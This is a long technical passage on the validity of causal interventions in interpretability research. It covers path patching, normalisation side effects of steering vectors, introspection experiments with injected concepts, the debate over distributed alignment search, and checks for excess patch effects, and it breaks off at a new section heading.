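Later components can compensate for a change in X. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a head adds 1 to a logit and a later layer responds by adding −0.7. To measure the direct effect of X, a researcher has to stop the change from spreading to later components. Path patching does this by sending a component's new value along some routes and its old value along others.

| Run | Head's term | Later layer's term | Logit | Change |
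|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1 | −0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Head zeroed everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Head zeroed on the direct route only | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1 |
| Head zeroed only as input to the later layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.7 |

The ablation lowers the logit by 0.3, but path patching shows a direct effect of −1 and an opposing effect of 0.7 through the later layer. These add up to the total effect because the logit here is a simple sum. In a real network, the effects may not add up to the total, since the effect along one path can depend on what happens along another.

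*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which mapped the IOI circuit, introduced path patching. The researchers run the original prompt with one head's output taken from another prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and save the value that reaches a chosen receiver, such as the final residual stream. They then run the original prompt again and patch only the receiver, with the saved value. The network recomputes its MLPs and normalisation in the first run, so a "direct" effect here means one that avoids other attention heads. McGrath and colleagues also hold the MLPs and normalisation fixed, so the two methods can give different direct effects for the same head.

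*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) applies path patching to prompts that give the year a war began and have the model complete a later year for its end. In one test, the researchers replaced an MLP's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a prompt in which the war began in 1701. If the MLP normally favours years after the start year, the replaced contribution favours years after 1701, including many that are too early for the original prompt. Any resulting errors come from the MLP's direct effect on the logits, not from its effect on later components.

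Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. A two-layer network with the output f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Replacing x₃ alone tests the route through both layers. When this method was used to check a standard account of how a small transformer continues a phrase it has seen earlier in the text, the routes in the account explained only 28.2 per cent of the relevant effect. Adding routes through first-layer heads that pass on information about their own token, and similar local routes, raised the share to 48.6 per cent.

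In Woodward's terms, measuring a direct effect takes two interventions, one that changes X and one that holds later components fixed, and both can be ideal. Zeroing the head only as input to the later layer is harder to describe, because the head seems to have two values at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues remove this difficulty by treating copies of the head as separate variables, so that the edit changes only one of them.

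### Edits that change more than the named feature

Compensation results from the change in X, but an edit can also change other causes of Y directly. This is common when X is a feature that shares its neurons with other features. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of methods for editing models, notes that neurons often respond to several features. Suppose one neuron fires for both legal language and French text. Zeroing it on an English contract removes only its signal for legal language, but zeroing it on a French contract removes both signals. If the signal for French affects the output, the edit is fat-handed with respect to legal language on the French contract, though not on the English one.

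Many researchers therefore edit features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation x as a sum of feature directions, most of them at zero strength on any given input:

x = Σ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε

Here aⱼ is the strength of feature j, vⱼ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Subtracting aⱼvⱼ from x leaves ε in place. Replacing x with the edited sum also deletes ε, which can change the output even if aⱼ was already zero.

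Even a well-isolated feature may have several functions. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning practitioners a tool for suppressing or amplifying such features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One feature represented "woman" and influenced how CLIP classified a person's occupation. All eight corrected the model's mistakes on the test images, but participants also raised the risk of "ripple effects" elsewhere, which the study did not measure.

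Steering vectors have a similar problem, because a vector carries everything that differed between the activations used to make it. One recipe for a "bread" vector takes the activation on "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activation on the same request about other words. The result may represent food, household objects and common words as well as bread. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 500 concepts in the model Gemma3-27B and found that the main direction of variation accounted for 18.4 per cent of the differences between them. This direction seems related to certainty, because it promotes words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. A vector made for an ordinary noun may therefore also change how certain the model is.

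### How normalisation spreads an edit

Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, remarking that high-level analyses often ignore it. But because it rescales every coordinate, a large edit to one feature can weaken all the others. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and a researcher adds the steering vector (0, 0, 5). The vector is perpendicular to the stream and equally long, so by Pythagoras the new length is 5√2, or about 7.07. With root-mean-square normalisation, the next component receives:

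| | Residual stream | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (3, 4, 0) | (1.04, 1.39, 0) |
| After the edit | (3, 4, 5) | (0.73, 0.98, 1.22) |

The edit didn't change the first two coordinates of the stream, but the next component receives them at 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of their former strength. More generally, adding a perpendicular vector k times as long as the stream reduces everything else to 1/√(1 + k²) of its former strength, which is 99.5 per cent for k = 0.1, 89 per cent for k = 0.5 and 45 per cent for k = 2.

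At the last layer, the same process makes the model less certain. If the right answer leads the only other likely answer by 4 logits, it gets about 98.2 per cent of the probability the two share. Adding a vector that is perpendicular to the activation, equally long, and neutral between the two answers cuts the lead to 2.83 and the share to 94.4 per cent, whatever the vector represents.

Whether the route bypasses X depends on how the researcher defines X. If X is the whole residual stream at the site, every effect of the edit passes through X. The same is true if X is the third coordinate before normalisation, because raising it from 0 to 5 lengthens the stream and weakens the other features. But if X is the third coordinate after normalisation, as the next component receives it, the change in the stream's length affects X and the other two coordinates separately. If those coordinates affect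 Y, the edit violates I3.

Mechanistic Validity treats the way normalisation responds to zero ablation as a possible confounding path. This is a mistake if X is the ablated component's output, because normalisation is then responding to the change in X. The concern is more reasonable when the claim is about a particular mechanism. A researcher who says that a "danger" direction causes refusal usually means that later layers read the danger signal and produce a refusal. If the model instead refuses because a long steering vector has weakened its reading of the user's harmless purpose, that explanation is wrong, even though the effect may still pass through X.

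Freezing the divisor at its value from the unedited run prevents the edit from changing the other coordinates through normalisation. In the example, the first two coordinates stay at 1.04 and 1.39, and the third enters at 1.73. Shrinking the edited stream back to its original length doesn't help, because rescaling a vector doesn't change the result of normalising it. However, with the divisor frozen, the next component receives a vector 1.41 times as long as normalisation would ever give it. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing normalisation, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the stream's length most.

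### Scoring the target and everything else

An edit that changes the right answer may also change answers it should have left alone, so a good test has to measure both. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests a model on several attributes of the same thing, such as a city's continent and language. A researcher might edit the representation of Paris with information from Tokyo, aiming to make the model place Paris in Asia without changing its answer about the language. The "cause" score measures how often the target attribute takes Tokyo's value, and the "isolate" score measures how often the other attributes keep Paris's values.

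RAVEL's overall score is the average of its cause and isolation scores, which can be misleading. Making no edit scores 0 for cause and 1 for isolation. Copying the whole representation of Tokyo would score close to 1 for cause and 0 for isolation. Both average about 0.5, although neither separates one attribute from another. In the earlier two-feature example, removing the part along the reading direction would do well on cause but could fail on isolation. Even a perfect isolation score covers only the attributes that the benchmark tests.

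### What random vectors can rule out

Another common control is to add a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 1/64. The random vector therefore contains very little of any particular feature, but it lengthens the stream about as much as a perpendicular steering vector would. If the steering vector changes the answer and many random vectors do not, the added length alone probably doesn't explain the change.

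A random vector of the same length as the steering vector does not fully control for normalisation when the steering vector is not perpendicular to the stream. If the stream and the steering vector both have length 5 and the cosine between them is 0.5, their sum has length 8.66, compared with about 7.07 when a random vector is added. Normalisation then reduces features perpendicular to the steering vector to 58 per cent of their strength, but only to about 71 per cent in the random control. Choosing random vectors that give the edited stream the same final length as steering does removes this mismatch.

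Comparison with random vectors cannot show that the named concept caused the effect. If a "bread" vector changes an answer by making the model more certain, a random vector will usually fail to reproduce the effect because it contains little of the certainty direction. Tigges and colleagues' experiment on film reviews therefore shows that the sentiment direction is special, but not that it carries only sentiment. A better test uses vectors for other concepts, made by the same method and matched for length. If a "justice" vector changes the answer as much as a "bread" vector does, the effect probably comes from something the two vectors share.

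### Models that report an injected thought

Some language models may have a counterpart to the placebo effect in the drug trial, because they can sometimes report that someone has edited their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added a steering vector for one of 50 words. A model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of these trials at the best layer and strength, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

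The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so being told about injections cannot explain the difference. A closer comparison is a drug trial in which patients infer from side effects that they have received the real drug, and their raised expectations then help them recover. Similarly, a steered model may be reacting to the disturbance in its activations rather than to the concept.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a closely related problem, in which an intervention may lead a model to report its internal state accurately by a route that doesn't pass through that state. Naming the concept is especially open to this objection, since a "bread" vector makes the model more likely to say "bread" in any case. Morris and Plunkett first thought that the yes-or-no question about detection avoided the problem, but they later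 added a note that it might not.

Injections may lead models to report detection just by making them more likely to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this entirely explained the rise in "yes" answers in small open models, because questions such as whether the moon is made of green cheese showed the same shift. Lindsey found no such increase on unrelated questions in Opus 4.1. Macar and colleagues also give evidence that no single direction produces "yes" answers in Gemma3-27B. If one did, adding the difference between two concepts' vectors and subtracting it could not both trigger detection, but both did for 23.3 per cent of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested.

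Another possibility is that the model detects a disturbance without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Averaged over injection strengths, detection peaked at 53.9 per cent of coherent answers in Qwen3-235B and 31.7 per cent in Llama 3.1 405B. Correct identification never exceeded 13.9 and 12.9 per cent respectively, and neither model reported an injection on control trials. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. Mentioning the right word earlier in the conversation raised identification by up to 17.7 percentage points, but detection by at most 11.4. These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual, then guesses what it is.

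The control questions also measured side effects. With injections at one layer and strength that gave high detection rates, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it detected feeling as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes to the original question more often than to either of these, so a general tendency to agree with odd claims cannot explain all of the detections. At many other layers, however, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

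Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) tried to rule out some simpler explanations by injecting a concept only during an earlier turn. They removed the steering vector before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B about it, and they fixed the text of the earlier turn in advance so that it held no evidence of the injection. When the model was given a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8 per cent without an injection to 39.9 per cent with one. Responses to questions with clear factual answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, but responses to questions that confused the model shifted by up to 25.8 points. Random vectors of matched length had almost no effect.

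Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Under the best prompt, its internal predictions carried 1.66 bits of information about the right choice, out of a possible 3.17. This is evidence that the injection produced more than a general signal that something was wrong, although the model never identified two of the nine concepts. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being more likely to mention it after steering. Their objection is a serious one because the stored activations from the earlier turn still carry the concept when the model answers.

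Macar and colleagues traced part of the mechanism in Gemma3-27B. Some early features respond to disturbances along many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different injected concepts activate different early features, but their effects converge on the same later ones. Removing the model's refusal direction also changed its reports about its own internal states. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false reports on trials without an injection rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

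Whether detection bypasses the injected concept depends on what triggers it. If the model detects a strong representation of bread in a conversation unrelated to bread, the strength of the concept is one cause of the report, so the route passes through X, whereas it bypasses X if any large disturbance can trigger detection. The evidence suggests a mixture of the two. Lindsey found that random vectors could trigger detection, but only on 9 of 100 trials, and they had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8. Real concept vectors worked best at strengths of 2 and 4.

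In ordinary steering experiments, researchers don't ask the model about injections, and the model may rarely report them. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Without the explanatory document, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' injections raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. However, models may react internally more often than they report. In trials where their models denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald found that middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model has not reacted to an edit just because its answer doesn't mention it.

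## The dispute over learned subspace patches

When several features share the same neurons, patching one feature requires finding the direction that represents it. One popular method trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired output. Such a patch affects the output by design, but researchers disagree about whether it does so by changing a variable the network uses.

### How distributed alignment search works

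Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. DAS starts from an algorithm the network might be carrying out. Under their definition of causal abstraction, a researcher may rotate the activations before pairing them with the algorithm's variables, and DAS learns the rotation from examples.

Take indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. One possible algorithm works out whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. To look for that position variable, DAS repeats three steps:

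1. Run the algorithm on a base prompt with the position variable set to its value on a source prompt, and record the answer c.
2. Run the network on the base prompt, patching only the part of the activation that lies along some trial directions V.
3. Adjust V by gradient descent to make c more probable, without changing the network's weights.

Over N pairs of prompts, training minimises

L(V) = −(1/N) Σ log p(cₖ | base prompt k, patched activation k),

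which is the loss that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives for DAS. The researcher then tries V on new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer.

This loss depends only on the network's output after a patch. Any direction can lower the loss if its value differs between the two prompts and changing it moves the output toward the intended answer, even if the network does not rely on that direction when its activations are unedited.

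### A patch that works through an idle direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how these two properties can come from unrelated parts of a network. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x) when the input is x. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but it is causally disconnected, so no value it could take would change the output. The second unit is dormant. It is 0 on every input, so swapping its value between inputs does nothing, but any nonzero value would change the output.

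The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one. When we patch from x = 1 into x = −1 along v, the source activation minus the base activation is (2, 0, 2). Its dot product with v is √2, so the patch adds √2·v = (1, 1, 0) to the base activation.

| What the patch replaces | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| All three units | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
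| The third unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The second unit | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The first and second units | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

The output becomes 1, as if the input had changed, although the third unit still holds −1. The patch takes the difference between the prompts from the first unit and passes half of it to the second unit, where it affects the output. Patching both units completely has no effect, so patching one direction within a pair of units can change the output more than patching the whole pair.

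Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in the MLPs of real transformers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's 3,072 hidden units feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are disconnected. These dimensions can still carry information about the prompt, because the MLP reads the residual stream. The MLP's output weights can produce practically any vector in the residual stream, so some hidden direction will write whatever the later layers respond to. An MLP may therefore contain a direction that seems to carry a signal just because the MLP sits between the component that sends the signal and the one that receives it.

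### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the indirect object identification task. Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, and that the name movers in later layers read it. It had found no significant role for the layer 8 MLP. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS at the final token, on both the hidden units of this MLP and the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, using names and sentence templates that had not appeared in training.

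| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

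A reduction above 100 per cent means the wrong name is ahead on average. The direction in the MLP behaves much like (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the small network. It has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole MLP does not shift the output the expected way, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which can't reflect anything the MLP learned.

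Makelov and colleagues count the direction in the residual stream as a success. Removing its disconnected part, which for this test meant the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend, made little difference. They also computed, without DAS, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. The heads known to send the position signal also write along the DAS direction. Earlier layers' contributions at the final token all pass through the residual stream, so the signal from earlier components can't bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream instead of inside MLPs.

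### Editing facts that a layer may not store

In a second experiment, reported in the conference version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could produce correctly, such as the locations of two landmarks, and trained a separate direction for each pair. Patching an MLP along this direction often replaced one answer with the other. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching all of the MLP's hidden units did almost nothing.

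This bears on a puzzle about ROME, a method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that permanently rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output weights. Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME works even in layers that don't appear to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, an edit to the activations along one direction closely approximates ROME's change to the weights. They scored edits by how far they raised the false answer's probability, on a scale where 1 means the false answer became certain. Without the direction's disconnected part, every score fell below 0.001. A successful edit therefore shows that a researcher can insert a fact at that layer, but not that the model stored the original fact there.

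### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see Makelov et al.'s results as ordinary facts about how networks represent information across many units.

Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and checking whether patching along the remainder still works. Wu and colleagues first apply this test to the small network. For the third unit, the direction everyone regards as sound, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output only to 1.8 instead of 5. This is just 20 per cent of the direction's original effect, so the direction would fail the test.

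The 20 per cent figure depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because its remainder points the same way. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40 per cent of the effect, twice as much as the sound direction. The test cannot pick out the third unit with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right about the small network. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions instead of one, which makes directions easier for the test to tell apart, and there it did separate the two DAS directions.

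Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a good direction may well have a disconnected part. In the small network, inputs move the hidden units along (1, 0, 1), but the change in the first unit never affects the output. A network need not confine its representations to the dimensions that later layers use. They add that ordinary patches of whole components also change disconnected dimensions, and nobody calls those patches illusory.

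They also describe the small network differently. Rotating its first two units gives the coordinates p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the three units. The output is √2·p + √2·q + h₃, and on an ordinary run these three terms equal x, −x and x. So the network can be seen as computing x − x + x, with p as one of two positive copies of the input. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes p but not q or h₃, so on this description it is as clean as patching the third unit.

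Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. Patching the MLP direction reversed only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They distrust the other measure, the reduction in the right name's lead, because it can be large even when the output barely changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead in logits halves but the answer stays the same.

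The experiment was far from that example. The average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and cutting that lead by 46.7 per cent would lower the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Several components usually contribute to a signal in GPT-2, so Makelov and colleagues would not expect one component alone to reverse many answers.

The objection to the factual experiment is harder to answer. Training and testing a direction on a single pair of facts tests only whether some direction makes the model return the source prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues expect many such directions to exist, and would instead train on many examples and test on others. The conference version, which Geiger co-authored, says the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. But overfitting doesn't explain the result for names, because that test used new names and templates.

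The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they got an accuracy of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. The two groups disagree about how to describe a patch to the MLP that has an effect anyway.

### Which condition is at stake

Makelov and colleagues take X to be the variable that carries the signal on ordinary runs, which is the third unit in the small network. The patch then fails I1, because the third unit keeps its value of −1. It also fails I3, because it affects the output through the second unit.

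On Wu and colleagues' view, X can be p. The patch sets p to its value on the source prompt, whatever the base prompt was, and leaves the other two coordinates unchanged, so I1, I2 and I3 all hold. The output changes because p changes, so p is a cause of the output on Woodward's definition. The dormant second unit is also a cause, since some intervention on it would change the output.

Both claims can therefore be true, but they address different questions. The second unit doesn't explain why the network gives different outputs for 1 and −1, because it is 0 for both inputs. The coordinate p differs between the two inputs, but q always cancels its contribution. Makelov and colleagues accept that a real MLP could contain two strong signals that cancel in this way. They think this is unlikely, partly because the argument for such directions applies to every MLP between two communicating components,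 and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

They also concede that the choice between the two descriptions is artificial in the small network, since a rotation swaps the roles of the directions. In GPT-2, a similar swap would have to mix an MLP's hidden units with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the program, and experiments often show that different components do different jobs. This favours describing the network by its components, though it doesn't prove that the network's variables must fall within those boundaries.

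In GPT-2, the patch can also be a reasonable intervention on a later variable, the position signal that the name movers read from the residual stream. The patch changes this signal by changing what the MLP writes. The heads that normally supply the signal still influence it, so the intervention is soft, like steering. It can support the claim that the name movers use this signal, but not the claim that the MLP provides it.

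### When a part does more than the whole

In the experiment on names, patching even the direction that Makelov and colleagues trust had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7 per cent against 123.6). Other researchers have reported similar results on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic features, where DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, argue that the higher score mostly reflects what DAS is trained to do, though it might instead mean that DAS isolates the feature more cleanly.

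Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. If the output is roughly linear over this range, patching the whole activation changes it by w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

These effects add up to w · Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. One direction's effect can exceed this total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number, which means that patching the others together would move the output the opposite way.

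In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, and patching along the direction perpendicular to that one changes it by −0.207. The halfway patch moves the first coordinate by 0.854 and the second by 0.354. If X is the first coordinate, this patch is fat-handed, and the excess over 1 comes from the second coordinate, in which the inputs don't differ.

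When w points the same way for every pair of prompts, the largest possible effect depends on the angle θ between w and the average Δ:

largest effect / whole effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ).

At 0 degrees the ratio is 1, so patching one direction never has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. The ratio is about 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured at the last layer on tasks with two possible answers.

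### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the final token. The model computes its prediction from this vector alone, so patching all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. They call this the total effect, T. Any effect larger than T is one that replacing the prompt does not produce.

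They trained single DAS directions from the same random starting points with different objectives. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the answer until it is almost certain. Under cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When the objective instead penalised the squared distance from T, the median effect was within 3 per cent of T. Only the objective had changed, so the size of the effect under cross-entropy cannot measure how strongly the network uses the feature.

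A valid patch could produce an excess if the source and base prompts also differ in a second feature that pushes the output the other way. A patch that isolates the first feature should then have a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Some of the benchmark's tasks on singular and plural subjects also change the noun, for instance from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only grammatical number changed. The excess was about the same size, and it appeared in all 84 combinations of model and task.

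The excess also generally persisted on new test prompts. On RAVEL, the benchmark of facts about cities and other entities, it did so in 223 of the 224 cases where an excess was possible. But it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction or template from the training sentences.

Patching one site inside the network usually has less than the total effect, T, so the fair comparison is with patching the whole activation at that site. Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped 78 tasks in the six smallest models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the difference between the prompts had reached. When they instead trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect at the site, it nearly did. Training it to match T still left a typical excess of 0.09 T.

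The mathematics is less exact inside the network. Ranking sites by the predicted maximum only partly matched ranking them by their actual excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one learned direction exceeded that maximum, mostly by changing attention in later layers. But the comparison between the learned direction and the whole activation doesn't depend on the approximation, because running the network measures both effects directly.

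### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that researchers who report a learned effect do three things:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, either alone or together with one other region of the layer if that gives it a larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, credit the excess to the training objective and not to the site.
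3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the patch with later layers' attention weights frozen at their base-run values, to see whether the effect depends on changes in attention. Their main example is a film review containing "this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which they gave to Qwen2.5-0.5B. The last row of the table uses a different sentence, about a doctor mentioning vaccination. All effects are multiples of T.

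| Site | DAS | Whole activation | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Final token, last layer | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | 0.43 |

The network uses "sweet" at layer 2, and patching the learned direction there has no more effect than patching the whole activation. At "cherished", most of the learned direction's effect is in excess of the whole activation's, and nearly all of that excess depends on changes in attention. At "very", the direction has a substantial effect even though the network seems to send nothing relevant through that site.

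The check considers only the size of a patch's effect, so a patch can pass for the wrong reason. In the small network with units (x, 0, x), patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as patching all three units, so its ratio is 1 and it passes. The direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a ratio above 1, but several independent tests support it, so the excess is a reason to discount the size of its effect rather than to abandon the direction.

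A low reference can also mislead. Patching the whole activation copies every feature that differs between the prompts, so two features with opposite effects could cancel and make a site look unused. Using source prompts that differ from the base prompt in only one respect reduces this risk.

### Hidden pathways

A patch that combines parts of two activations can put the network into a state that no prompt produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless states of this kind from those that activate hidden pathways, which are routes through the network that stay inactive on ordinary inputs.

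A departure δ is harmless to a layer with weights W if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) = Wh and the layer's output does not change. More generally, δ is harmless to everything downstream if adding it to any relevant activation does not change the final output. In the small network, any change to the first unit is harmless in this sense, but a change to the second unit is not, because it activates a path that contributes nothing on ordinary runs.

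The paper constructs synthetic networks in which a hidden pathway produces exactly the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts, so the experiment seems to confirm it. In other cases, a patch changes how the network would behave in situations the experiment never tests. As a partial remedy, the paper adds a penalty to DAS for patched activations that depart from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced these departures without lowering the accuracy of the patches.

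The length of the activation does not reliably show whether a patch has opened such a pathway. In the small network, the patched activation (0, 1, −1) has the same length as the natural activations (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, −1). Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that swapping an activation's component along one direction never moves it further than swapping the whole activation would.

Hidden pathways may arise through attention. If a head's score for a token rises along a direction a that is perpendicular to Δ, patching the whole activation leaves the score unchanged, to a first approximation. But patching along the direction halfway between a and Δ raises the score by half the product of their lengths, so a later token may start attending to a site it normally ignores.

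Their maps are consistent with this. At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Freezing attention removed about three-quarters of their total, but only 10 per cent of the total effect of patching whole activations. Nobody knows yet whether some unusual prompt could activate the same routes without an edit.

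### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS in its usual form can only rotate activations, which limits the alignments training can produce. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible function instead of only rotations, and prove that any network can then be aligned with any algorithm.

The proof rests on fairly weak assumptions, and two of them suggest why it works. Different inputs must produce different activations, and every possible output must have some activation that produces it. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the activation, look up the value the algorithm would assign, and, after a patch, choose an activation that produces the required output. The map itself performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

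Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps to reach 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights. They also fitted the task's algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which cannot do the task even after training. In a separate task, judging whether pairs of items match, linear maps fitted the algorithm better in the first layer than in later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

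Woodward's conditions do not prevent this, because the problem lies in the choice of variable. The map defines X, and an edit made through the map sets X exactly, so the edit can satisfy I1, I2 and I3 however contrived X is. Requiring linear maps removes the extreme cases, but some networks seem to store information non-linearly, and a linear search would miss that information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map to gain accuracy.

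They did find that the map needed for a perfect fit becomes simpler as a language model trains. That suggests comparing the trained network with a random one, using maps of the same complexity. If a simple map fits only the trained network, the fit probably reflects something the network learned. Linear maps need this comparison too, since Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

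## Independence from confounders

I4 requires the intervention to be statistically independent of every cause of Y that does not act through X. While the first three conditions concern what an edit does inside the network, I4 concerns how the researcher chooses which prompts to edit and which values to insert. The experimenter who looked up the air pressure before setting the barometer dial broke this condition. Setting the dial with a randomising device, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, is the obvious remedy.

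### Independence in a deterministic network

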